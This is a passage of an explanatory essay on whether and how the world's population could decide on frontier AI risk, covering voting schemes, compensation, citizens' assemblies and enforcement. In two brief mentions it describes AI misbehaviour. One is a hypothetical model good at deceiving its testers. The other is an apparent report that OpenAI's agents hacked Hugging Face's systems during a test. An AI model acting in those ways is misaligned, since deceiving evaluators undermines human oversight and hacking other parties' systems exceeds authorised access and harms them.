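Aguirre puts the world economy at roughly $100 trillion a year, so even the smaller payment for a one per cent risk would be more than four-fifths of annual world output, which no company could pay. One could conclude that nobody should run that risk, because the people taking it cannot cover its cost. But a large developer could afford the $8.2 billion for a one-in-a-million risk, so under this scheme it would have another strong reason to argue for a low estimate of the risk.

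The sums also depend on whose value of a statistical life one uses. Studies generally find lower values in poorer countries, because people have less money to spend on safety. Using local figures would make it cheaper to expose a Kenyan than an American to the same risk of death. A single worldwide value would avoid this, but it would be a political choice rather than a measure of what people would pay for safety.

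A more basic problem is that the method assumes small risks. Economists estimate the value partly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, and the average American worker's yearly risk of dying at work is about 1 in 30,000. A one per cent risk is about 300 times greater, but people usually want more than 300 times as much money to accept it. At some level of risk, many would refuse any sum, since the money is worthless to them if they die.

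The method also assumes that people die separately. If a technology gave everyone an independent one per cent chance of death, almost exactly 82 million people would die and about 8.1 billion would survive. The dead could leave their compensation to their children, and the survivors could ban the technology. If there were instead a one per cent chance that everyone died together, the expected number of deaths would still be 82 million. The formula gives the same price in both cases, even though in the second, if everyone died, nobody would be left to inherit the money or learn from the mistake, and every future generation would be lost too.

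A payment that people cannot refuse is a forced sale. If the nurse could stop the run by refusing the $10,000, she would have a veto, with all the problems that brings. Otherwise, the company would be paying her a price that somebody else had set for putting her at risk.

Nozick's argument also applies to people who lose from a ban. He thinks that if the public protects itself by forbidding an epileptic to drive, it must compensate him for the disadvantage, because driving is an ordinary activity that matters greatly in most people's lives. He words this principle to exclude someone who wants to play Russian roulette on unwilling strangers, or someone who has a special manufacturing process that endangers others. A frontier developer is much more like the manufacturer than the driver, so on this view a government that stopped a dangerous training run would owe the developer nothing. Patients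 waiting for a cure have a better claim to help, such as public money for safer medical research, which a government could provide without accepting the risk.

The table sets out the four forms as they would apply to a dangerous training run.

| Form | What it protects | What it leaves open | How it can lose its content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed and heard | The chance to learn of the danger, object and get an answer | Whether the objection changes anything | The company asks too late, keeps its risk estimate secret or never replies |
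| A counted vote | Equal influence over the decision | The safety of everyone on the losing side | Nobody holds the vote, one approval covers many runs, or voters cannot reverse the result |
| A power to block | Safety from a danger that others would accept | The losses of people who would have benefited | The project moves elsewhere, or the holder sells the veto |
| Compensation | The interests of people who survive and can use the money | Whether anyone agreed to the risk | The payer sets the price or underestimates the danger, or nobody survives to be paid |

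## Could the world's population make such a decision?

A hearing, a vote or a power to block is worth having only if people can use it. Many political theorists doubt that the world's population could use any of these, even on a question that concerns everybody. There are billions of people, they have little shared political life, and many live under governments that would answer in their place. Frontier AI adds to the difficulty because much of the work is secret and technical, it moves quickly, and the states where the developers are based could ignore the decision.

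### The size of the electorate

Dahl (1999), in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?*, argued that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". His main reason, quoted by Moravcsik (2004) in *Is There a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, is that citizens of democratic countries find it notoriously hard to control their own governments' foreign policy. Dahl therefore saw no reason to think that citizens of many countries could ever control an international body as effectively as they control decisions at home.

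Part of the problem is practical, and that part is manageable. India's 2024 election had about 970 million eligible voters, of whom some 640 million voted over six weeks. The world has about 5.8 billion adults, so a global referendum would be about six times as large. It would be expensive, and very hard to run in countries at war or without reliable population records.

Another objection is that a global vote would dilute each person's say. An American's vote for president in 2024 was one of about 155 million. If 60 per cent of the world's adults voted on a training run, her vote would be one of about 3.5 billion, so her share of the decision would be more than 20 times smaller. But only people who already have a vote on American AI policy would lose influence this way, and a nurse in Nairobi has no such vote.

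Voters with a tiny share of the decision do have little reason to study the question. Moravcsik replies that this is equally true of national democracies, and that critics should compare international bodies with those, not with an ideal. Most citizens ignore most issues most of the time. They leave the approval of medicines to experts, and they accept limits on majorities partly because they want protection against a catastrophic loss of life or liberty. Judged this way, he finds, the European Union is about as democratic as its member states because of checks between its institutions, control by national governments and an elected parliament.

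By that standard, an international AI regulator would not need a vote of eight billion people to be legitimate. But Moravcsik warns against generalising hastily from Europe, where every member state is a democracy. His standard also gives people only a very indirect say. The nurse would have a say only if Kenya had a real part in running the regulator and she had a real part in choosing Kenya's government.

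### Whether the world can act as one group

Another objection is that the world's people are not a group in the sense that democracy requires. Valentini examines several versions of this objection in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* The political scientist Robert Keohane, for example, says that humanity lacks a sense of common destiny and the habit of discussing public policy together. David Miller says that voters' interests and beliefs must converge to some extent, because democracy cannot cope with unlimited disagreement. Sarah Song's argument that equality among voters depends on solidarity also supports the objection.

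List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) argue in *Can There Be a Global Demos?* that the debate has focused too much on who belongs to a demos and too little on what a demos must be able to do. They count a group as an agent if it has something like beliefs and preferences and acts on them. Companies and well-functioning states qualify, while strangers sharing a subway carriage normally do not. For List and Koenig-Archibugi, a demos need only be capable of becoming part of a state-like agent through democratic organisation.

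A population's capacity to make such a decision can grow or disappear. List and Koenig-Archibugi think Iraq's population lacked it just after the 2003 invasion, and that Yugoslavia's population lost it as the country broke up. Europe's population has moved towards it over several decades, helped by institutions that came before any strong sense of European identity. List and Koenig-Archibugi hope the world's population could develop similarly, partly through discussion across borders.

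A group that acts together needs coherent preferences, and these can be missing even if everyone votes sincerely. Suppose the world had to choose between continuing at full speed, a short pause and a ban:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Continue | Pause | Ban |
| 33% | Pause | Ban | Continue |
| 32% | Ban | Continue | Pause |

The last group thinks a pause is the worst option because careful developers would stop and careless ones would catch up. Continuing then beats a pause by 67 to 33, a pause beats a ban by 68 to 32, and a ban beats continuing by 65 to 35. These majorities form a cycle, so whoever chose the order of the votes could choose the result. The cycle would not arise if everyone ranked the options along a single line from fastest to slowest, so a discussion that led people to see the question in the same terms would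 help even if they still disagreed about the answer.

A group must also hold together after a vote, with the losers accepting the result. Valentini agrees with the sceptics that a global democracy would not work at present, because the world's peoples lack the necessary trust and shared commitments, but she denies that this makes it a pointless ideal. When slavery was a normal part of society, nobody could have shown how to abolish it or what would replace it, yet giving up on abolition would have been a mistake. She also doubts that democracy depends on strong solidarity, since most existing democracies are too large for citizens to feel much of it towards one another.

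Her defence is less useful for frontier AI than for slow-moving problems, because trust between peoples might take generations to grow, while the dangerous training runs may come within a few years. But a decision about a single danger requires much less agreement than a shared government would. It does not require the democratic world state that Koenig-Archibugi, in *The Universal Republic*, considers as a possible solution to humanity's common problems. People who disagree about religion, taxation and individual rights could still agree that nobody should take a one per cent risk of killing them.

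### Governments that speak for their people

China has about 17 per cent of the world's population, and its citizens cannot freely campaign against their government's AI policy. Many other people live under governments that censor debate or falsify elections. In a global vote, those governments would in effect cast some of the ballots.

If governments dictated 30 per cent of the votes and all of them went to one side, that side would need only 29 per cent of the freely cast votes to win. Leaving out people in unfree countries would be worse in another way. They face the same danger, and those in China live near some of the leading developers, but they would be denied a say in the global decision because their own governments already deny them one.

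One solution to dictated votes is to require two majorities, one of all votes and one of the votes from countries where people can campaign and vote freely. A bloc of dictated votes could then help block a proposal but could not pass one alone. Somebody would have to decide which countries were free, and governments would dispute the list. Anonymous surveys would not need this list and might get more honest answers, though people who fear their government may also fear an interviewer.

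### Secrecy and technical difficulty

The philosophers Porter and Gibbons point out in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that properly understanding the risk of AI with the wrong goals requires a good grasp of computer science, decision theory and other demanding subjects. Few voters in any country have this knowledge.

Voters do not have to work out the risk themselves. Expertise can settle how likely a catastrophe is, but not how much risk is worth taking. A patient can decide whether to have an operation without being able to perform it, provided that the surgeon gives her an honest estimate of the risk. The best candidate to give voters such an estimate is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. *World Leaders at the UN Call to Rein in Superintelligence Race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the panel warned in September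 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling".

The panel can judge only the information it has, and developers keep most of their work private. They have good reasons to protect a model's weights and to withhold test results that would help somebody build a biological weapon. Those reasons do not apply to a developer's overall estimate of the danger, its record of accidents or the conditions under which it would stop. Voters need this information, and publishing it would give little to a thief.

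Inspectors could see the rest on the public's behalf, but most governments are not ready to do this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries. It found most relatively well prepared in setting up institutions but weaker in testing models and verifying what developers do. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Employees of Chinese technology companies contributed to the report, but its finding would not flatter them.

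### Decisions that take too long

In September 2024 the UN's members agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A later General Assembly resolution, listed in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), set out how the dialogue and the scientific panel would work. The first session took place in July 2026, so governments took 22 months to begin a discussion that cannot produce binding decisions.

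Haydn Belfield's estimate implies at most about 20 frontier training runs a year. At that rate, as many as 37 runs could take place in the time the UN took to prepare its first session. A worldwide vote on each run is therefore not feasible, and even a vote on one would probably come too late.

Legislatures have the same problem with medicines and aircraft, and they deal with it by making rules in advance and leaving inspectors to apply them. The world could similarly decide once how much danger is acceptable and which tests a model must pass. The 2026 report from the World Internet Conference recommends something close to this for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would face capability thresholds set in advance, have their systems tested before deployment, and keep the means to shut them down.

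Rules made in advance can miss a danger that nobody foresaw. A threshold for skill in biology, for example, would not catch a model that was bad at biology but very good at deceiving its testers. Requiring approval for any run outside the agreed categories would be safer, but it would also delay harmless work. That delay would still be much less of a burden than holding a referendum every few weeks.

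### States that refuse to comply

Valentini imagines a democratic world body for managing climate change. When Bangladesh and the Maldives are about to go under water, the body votes that polluters must pay, which obliges the United States to admit millions of refugees. She finds such a vote almost unthinkable today, and says the United States would very likely refuse to comply even if it happened.

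A world vote to halt frontier training would face the same obstacle. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, and the US government already rejects global governance of AI. No other country could force either of them to shut down a data centre without risking a war, which could itself be a catastrophe.

Other states have weaker means of pressure. Aguirre wants every country to exclude AI companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. Losing the EU market would hurt an American developer badly, while losing Kenya's would hardly matter, so smaller countries would have to act together. Equipment supply is another point of pressure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. But the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American military protection and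 would be reluctant to cut off American customers. Excluding a company from a market also does not stop it from training a model and selling it elsewhere.

States have sometimes given up a technology by agreement. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt its enemy's supply routes. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reports that a 1976 convention against the hostile use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. This is encouraging, but weather modification was easier to give up because rain was of limited use as a weapon, whereas governments expect AI to bring wealth and military power.

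Enforcement is the hardest of these problems because no method of voting can solve it. A worldwide decision would be closer to advice, at least until Washington and Beijing agree to be bound by it. Advice can still matter, because an American president who overrode a clear vote by most of humanity would have to defend that choice to American voters and allies, which no president has to do today because there is no such vote.

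### Whom each channel would count

The economist James Tobin, in *A Comment on Dahl's Skepticism*, asks what democratic governance would mean in a body whose members are states. The states differ vastly in population, and usually some are not democracies.

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Important resolutions need a two-thirds majority, which the 129 smallest members could supply, although they have only about 8 per cent of the world's population. Those resolutions would not bind the other members.

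In practice, influence at the UN does not follow votes either. In the week in September when Finland and Norway launched their call for common standards, three company chiefs spoke about the danger of frontier AI to the Security Council, the UN's most powerful body. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had hacked during a test that summer. Most people in the world have had no chance to discuss that danger with the Council.

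Weighting each state's vote by population would correct the imbalance between Tuvalu and India, but it would strengthen governments that do not represent their people. Seven governments (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) would together have about half the votes. China's government would have votes for all its citizens, including those who oppose its policies.

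A UN parliamentary assembly would let countries send members who disagree with one another. Its campaigners want national parliaments to choose the first members and direct elections to follow. The European Parliament developed this way. It started in 1952 with members of national parliaments and held its first direct elections in 1979. McKinnon (2019), in *Issues in Political Theory*, includes a case study of a global assembly that would legislate only on a restricted set of issues and leave the rest to national parliaments. Catastrophic risk would be a natural issue to give it. Some enthusiasts think campaign groups around the world could found such an assembly now, but Valentini thinks this is too optimistic because only a small part of the world's population takes part in their activities.

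A global referendum is the most direct channel and would count every adult equally. It is also the crudest, because voters could do little more than answer yes or no to a question somebody else had written. Children, who have the most years to lose, would not be counted, which would reduce the weight of countries with young populations.

The table compares the four channels, assuming a parliamentary assembly of 700 seats in proportion to population.

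| Channel | Kenya's weight | US weight | Who would answer for people in a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly (exists) | 1 vote of 193 | 1 vote of 193 | Their government |
| State votes weighted by population | 0.7% | 4% | Their government, with more weight if the country is large |
| Parliamentary assembly | 5 seats | 29 seats | Members whom their government allows |
| Global referendum | About 0.5% | About 5% | The people themselves, if the ballot is secret and the count honest |

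Kenya does slightly better under any of the three proposals than it would if seats were allocated by money or computing power, but its share is small in all of them. The nurse's best hope of influence is that people in many countries share her interest in not dying, so it is important to know what they think.

### What people worldwide think

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries. Across these countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16 per cent in South Korea to about half of adults in the United States and Italy. Only 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans.

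In the same year, the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG published a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, which is reasonable evidence that people across very different societies want somebody to set limits.

Support for regulation in these surveys is poor evidence about which limits people want. Someone can favour regulation because she worries about fraud, her job or her children's homework, and have no view on extinction. Both surveys also took place before the events of 2026, including the hacking of Hugging Face. Cremer and Kemp report research in which ordinary people's answers about extinction depended heavily on how the survey framed the question. Both researchers want more surveys, and methods that give people time to think and discuss.

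People worldwide probably have usable views on whether anyone should be allowed to endanger them without rules, but few usable views on whether a particular training run should go ahead at a risk of one in a thousand. This is a reason to ask the broad question first. Many people would also need information before they voted, particularly in countries like Kenya where AI has received less attention.

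### Would a wider say lower the risk?

People could have a right to a say even if they used it badly. But if a worldwide decision made extinction more likely, that right would be hard to defend to the people who died as a result. Researchers disagree about whether democracy reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects.

Cremer and Kemp argue for democratising decisions about catastrophic risks, for three reasons. The first is that humanity's future is a shared project, so excluding some views needs a compelling justification. The second, drawing on work by Hélène Landemore and others, is that diverse groups make better judgements than narrow ones. The third is that ordinary people restrain extreme plans, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that could kill them.

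Their evidence for the brake comes from several fields. Democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. Citizens who study climate change together often become more willing to act. They contrast this with the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons in the United States, where the president alone can order a launch. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths in countries whose governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster.

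Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk, though they do not claim that it fails to. Voters are ignorant, because learning about politics takes an individual time and changes almost nothing. They are often irrational, because abandoning a mistaken belief may lose them friends. And elected politicians concentrate on the short term, because voters reward visible benefits now and future generations cannot punish them. Porter and Gibbons argue that these defects justify doubt even without examining the alternatives, which may be worse. They compare this to a gambler with only minutes to bet on a series of races, who sees one badly injured horse and has reason to doubt that it will win them all, even though he has not seen the others.

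The dispute about group judgement depends partly on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time if each voter is right 52 per cent of the time, but only about 10 per cent of the time if each is right 48 per cent of the time. In the second case, adding voters makes the majority even less likely to be right. Porter and Gibbons think that voters have a worse than even chance of being right on many important issues, including existential risk. It is also doubtful that voters would judge independently, because billions of people would be relying on the same few sources, and a company's misleading estimate would push them all the same way.

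The three defects they describe are not equally serious in a worldwide decision on AI. Short-termism comes largely from politicians' wish for re-election, and a single referendum has no candidates. Ignorance would probably be worse than in a national election. However, their comparison is between democracy and unnamed systems that might do better. For frontier AI, the existing alternative is decisions by a few executives and officials, who understand the technology but have short-term incentives of their own.

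Cremer and Kemp's evidence has limits too. They mention the common complaint that the public is far too cautious about genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Such caution is only loosely related to actual danger, and might lead people to ban a useful, safe system while ignoring an obscure, deadly one. A wider electorate also may not be more cautious than an American one. If the attitudes in the Pew survey carried over to a vote, extending it from Americans to the rest of the world would reduce the share of worried voters.

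A wider say would therefore not guarantee a slower pace. Its more reliable benefit would be to bring in people who have no financial interest in the result and can ask for the evidence. Cremer and Kemp propose that policies meant to reduce existential risk should go through deliberative assemblies and then need approval from a larger group of citizens. This would partly answer Porter and Gibbons' worry, since people would study the question before voting.

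### What infeasibility excuses

Valentini's point about impractical votes excuses the lack of a world referendum before the next training run, but it does not excuse every obstacle to a global decision. Some obstacles, such as the number of voters and the lack of trust between peoples, are nobody's fault. Others persist because the people who would lose power maintain them. A government cannot reasonably call a global decision impossible when the main reason is that it would refuse to obey. A company that sets the pace of its own work cannot reasonably say it is moving too fast to consult anyone.

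Valentini argues that an ideal is worth pursuing only if people can reach it without excessive moral cost. She thinks a just world attainable only through a third world war would fail that test. Using force to impose a worldwide vote on a nuclear power would fail it too.

Medicine offers a guide for developers who cannot ask everyone at risk for consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient to save his life, but she has to put off optional surgery until he wakes. A developer who continues because stopping would leave everyone in greater danger is claiming an emergency, and owes the people at risk the evidence for it. If the reason is that the next model will be profitable, there is no emergency, and the developer has to wait for consent.

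## What have global citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls achieved?

A few hundred people from all over the world can meet within months, whereas a worldwide referendum on frontier AI could not take place soon. Since 2009 organisers have brought such groups together several times, mainly to discuss climate change. Despite coming from very different countries, participants were able to discuss technical questions and reach conclusions, but governments and companies have rarely acted on them.

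### How the two methods work

Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery. They usually send invitations to thousands of random addresses, then draw again from the people who reply so that the final group matches the population in age, sex, education and other respects. For the UK's 2020 climate assembly, they invited 30,000 households, about 1,700 people volunteered, and 108 took part.

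The members then go through three phases, which International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, calls learning, deliberation and decision-making. They hear from experts and question them, then talk in small groups with a facilitator who makes sure everybody gets to speak. Finally, they write recommendations, adopt them by vote or consensus, and deliver a report to whoever set up the assembly. In their article for Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and Wilson cite an OECD count of up to 800 assemblies, most of them local, in more than 30 countries.

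The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. Pollsters survey a random sample and invite some of the respondents to an event, often over a weekend. Participants read briefing papers, discuss them in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Then they answer the same questionnaire again. They do not write recommendations or try to agree, so the result measures how many people hold each view before and after.

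A deliberative poll in Brussels in 2007 brought together 362 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union. The share who wanted to raise the retirement age rose from 26 to 40 per cent. The organisers could report this shift even though a majority still did not favour raising the age, whereas an assembly would have had to recommend something about retirement.

Careful organisers also survey a control group of people who did not attend, because opinions can shift for other reasons, such as a story in the news. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a deliberative poll with a control group on three uses of AI by public authorities: relocating refugees, moving people from welfare into work, and deciding on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning more about each use. The control group makes it likely that the event caused the change, but it cannot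 show that the briefing was fair, because a misleading briefing could also change people's minds.

### From a day of voting to 68 hours online

The main international exercises have differed greatly in size and length.

| Exercise | Who took part | How organisers chose them | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Wide Views on Global Warming, 2009 | About 4,000 people in 38 countries | National partners recruited about 100 people for each meeting to match local demographics | One day, with the same questions everywhere |
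| World Wide Views on Climate and Energy, 2015 | About 10,000 people in 76 countries | The same method | One day |
| Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, 2021 | 100 people from 49 countries | A lottery of places on the map, then a draw among local candidates | 68 hours online over 11 weeks |
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Random selection | Small groups online |
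| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Random selection | Small groups online |
| Global Assembly on Food and Climate, 2026 | 105 people from 60 countries and territories | A lottery of places on the map, then a draw among local candidates | 42 hours online over eight weeks |

The Danish Board of Technology, which specialises in public consultation, coordinated the 2009 World Wide Views meetings before the UN climate conference in Copenhagen. About nine in ten participants thought it urgent to reach a deal there, but the conference ended without a binding treaty. At the 2015 meetings, about seven in ten participants thought UN climate negotiations had not done enough, and about two-thirds wanted a legally binding goal of zero emissions by the end of the century. Six months later, the Paris Agreement set a goal of balancing emissions and removals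 in the second half of the century. Negotiators had already been discussing such a goal, so the meetings may not have influenced it. Participants voted only after their discussions, so we can't tell whether the meetings changed their opinions.

The 2021 assembly replaced this broad, shallow format with a small group that met for much longer. Its members presented a declaration at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, and UN secretary-general António Guterres praised it as a way to "accelerate action through solidarity and people power". But the declaration had no formal status in the negotiations, and the members were still meeting when the conference ended.

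### The food assembly and two climate summits

The organisers of the 2021 assembly hoped the next one would be more closely connected to the negotiations. In September 2024 they launched a plan for a core assembly of 300 people and many local discussions. Democracy Without Borders reported that Brazil intended to put it "at the heart of COP30", the climate conference to be held in Belém in November 2025. By 2025 the plan was for 150 members, with 10,000 participants across the whole project by the time of the conference, according to CarbonCopy's *Assemblis' purpose is to support the Global Mutirão*. The assembly had 105 members and started its discussions in January 2026, two months after COP30.

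Its selection method is the best model so far for a global assembly on another subject. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* explains that an algorithm picked points on a world map, using a NASA database to favour places where more people live. The organisers capped the numbers from each country and region, required at least 60 countries, and gave slightly better odds to people in the countries most vulnerable to climate change. They then found a community organisation near each point, which recruited five to ten candidates. A second algorithm chose one candidate per point so that the group would resemble the world's population in age, gender, education and other characteristics.

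The organisers paid the members, and a local host gave each one practical help and translation. Members met in working groups arranged by time zone to consider what changes, if any, people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change. They finished on 14 March with consensus on 22 "calls to action". Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* describes how one member, Anna Mbabazi, continued the discussion with people in her village in Uganda.

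The effect on governments is much harder to find. On 20 November 2025 the Brazilian presidency launched a "Citizens' Track" for climate talks. The press release, PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025), promised ordinary people "a direct, formal role in shaping international climate policy". The next conference, COP31 in Antalya, was the first at which governments could have responded to the 22 calls. *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026) reports that it ended without agreement on its main text because of divisions over fossil fuels, climate finance and how to make the transition fair. The first day focused on food, farming and health, but *A Disappointing UN Climate Summit Concludes With Little Action on Food Systems* (Gustin, 2026) found that little came of it.

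The assembly did not cause that failure, and its recommendations could not influence an agreement that governments never reached. But it had a host government's backing, a year of preparation and an official channel, and still had little effect on what governments decided. That is some reason to doubt that a global assembly could slow a race between the United States and China.

### What Meta learned and what it did

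Meta has used deliberative polling on its own products. In 2022 it ran a forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, and asked people how to deal with harassment in virtual reality. The 2023 forum, on generative AI, took place in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans or use a person's past conversations, as long as users know about it. According to Landemore, the generative AI forums also covered cultural sensitivities and how long companies keep data.

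These forums showed that thousands of people in many countries can deliberate online at once. There is less evidence that Meta gave up any control. In August 2025, after all three forums, journalists revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab that helped run the forums, responded in *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) that the rules for AI are often set "by a small group of the same people, behind closed doors". Meta also chose the forums' topics, which included chatbots' manners and use of data but not how much catastrophic risk a company may take.

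### Proposals for an assembly on AI

In September 2024 Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, published *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI*. It described five templates:

- a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly on AI
- a series of dialogues in many places around the world
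- a process that uses technology to collect and combine the views of large numbers of people
- adding AI to the agenda of deliberative exercises that already exist

Adding AI to existing exercises would cost the least, but catastrophic risk would then get only a few hours in someone else's programme. A citizens' review would suit that risk better. The UN's scientific panel on AI already reports on the evidence, and a group of citizens could respond each year by saying whether the risk it describes is acceptable.

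Landemore proposed in August 2026 to combine several of these ideas in three tiers that run at different speeds. First, the consultation through companies' chatbots would produce, within months, a short text on what people want AI to do and what they want it never to do. Next, participants would discuss that text with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it. Local and national citizens' assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. If dangerous systems arrived sooner than expected, the world would at least have the first text.

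That plan is sensible when nobody knows how much time is left. But if the slower tiers never followed, for lack of money or interest, companies could keep citing a text that their own products had drafted.

The Citizens' Track on AI is the only one of these efforts with an organisation behind it. It borrows its name and approach from the climate talks, and about 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises its white paper, which four authors launched in Geneva in July 2026 around the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They ask the leaders of AI governance to create "docking points" in official meetings, where delegates must hear and consider the results of public deliberation, and ask funders to pay for community assemblies and the institutions that would connect them to those meetings.

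Many of the local events would be easier to join than a citizens' assembly but less representative. Davies (2026), in *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, distinguishes formal citizens' assemblies from community assemblies, which are shorter, and from community conversations, which last up to three hours and are open to anyone. People who spend an evening discussing AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours. Delegates can learn from such events what worries people, but not what share of the population has each worry.

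By December 2026 no independent global assembly on AI had met. On 31 July Connected by Data (2026), the Track's temporary secretariat, wrote that the next steps had no dedicated budget and that raising money was a priority. The University of Sheffield had provided seed funding for a collection of more than 80 case studies of public participation in AI. In September the Track held workshops in San Francisco, Washington and online, and it planned to write a toolkit for community assemblies during October. The aim is for hundreds of these assemblies to contribute to the next UN dialogue in 2027.

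Even if the money comes, catastrophic risk may not be high on the agenda. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) named four priorities from the UN's list of themes: building countries' capacity to use AI, its social and ethical effects, compatible rules between countries, and transparency with human oversight. It did not choose safe and trustworthy AI, which was also on the list. The choice is reasonable for a network of community groups, whose members may be dealing with an unfair benefits algorithm this year. An assembly on extinction risk would need a sponsor who wanted that question asked.

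### An assembly as a witness between rivals

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a different role for an assembly. In their September 2026 essay, they argue that company leaders and governments would prefer to slow down together but do not trust one another to do it. They compare this to the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau that game theorists use, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes.

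In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the American government thinks there is a probability p that China will slow down, then slowing down is worth 4p to the United States, while racing is worth 2 whatever China does. So the United States should slow down if p is greater than one half. Each country needs enough confidence that the other will slow down, rather than a world government to force it. Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness whom both sides believe. Inspectors hired by companies can provide some of the verification, and a citizens' assembly that represented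 humanity and was independent of companies and governments could be the witness.

The argument depends on the value of a lead. If racing while the other side slows down is worth 3 instead of 2, racing is worth 2 + p on average, where p is the chance that the other side slows down, and the United States should slow down only if p is above two-thirds. If a lead is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by racing whatever the other does, and no witness can help. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead "that might ruin everyone". There is some evidence that company leaders agree. When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Neither government has been as clear, and officials who think the winner will dominate the next century may value the lead at 5.

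Trust is also harder to establish with more developers. If each of ten developers had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35 per cent.

It is less obvious why the witness should be a citizens' assembly. Its members could not search for a hidden data centre or judge on their own whether a test of a model was sound. They could choose the inspectors, question them in public and publish their answers, without having to promote a company or obey a government. But American and Chinese officials would look closely at who the members were. An assembly of 105 with seats in proportion to population would have about 18 members from China and four from the United States. The Americans might object to that imbalance and to the pressure China could put on its citizens and their families. The Chinese might object that Western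 charities had recruited the members. Both might be more willing to trust a technical agency with inspectors from each side, although that would leave out the countries of the other 83 members, which also bear the risk.

### Can a hundred people represent eight billion?

A 105-seat assembly has one member for every 78 million people. Even if everyone had the same chance of selection, there would be nearly a 50 per cent chance that it included no Kenyans. A view held by one per cent of the world's people, about 82 million, would have no supporter in roughly a third of such assemblies.

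The sample is more reliable when opinion is lopsided. Suppose that 60 per cent of people worldwide, after studying the question, would reject a training run with a one per cent risk of extinction. A majority of a random group of 105 would then vote against the run about 98 per cent of the time. If only 52 per cent would reject it, a majority of the group would vote against it only about two-thirds of the time. A narrow vote in an assembly should therefore not settle the question. Repeating the assembly with different members would show whether the first result was due to chance in who was selected.

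These figures assume a perfect lottery, but invitees can refuse, and those who accept may differ from those who decline. In the British climate assembly, fewer than 6 per cent of invited households produced a volunteer. The organisers partly corrected for this by asking volunteers how concerned they were about climate change and matching the group to public opinion. Organisers of an assembly on AI could do the same with worry about AI. Another weakness of the global lotteries is that a local organisation finds the candidates and may approach people it already knows.

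The Global Citizens' Assembly says it keeps its assemblies small so that members can have a proper conversation, and that local assemblies can involve many more people. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests using AI tools to summarise contributions from far more people than a room can hold. That would let more people contribute, but it would not give everyone the time, the briefing and the arguments with strangers that lead people to reconsider their views.

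### Who chooses the question?

Organisers have great influence over an assembly before its members meet, because they write the question, invite the experts and prepare the scenarios. The food assembly's question was fair in allowing the answer that nothing should change. But its subject reflected Brazil's role as a major food producer, and members could not choose to spend their 42 hours on fossil fuels, the issue that helped to wreck the Antalya conference.

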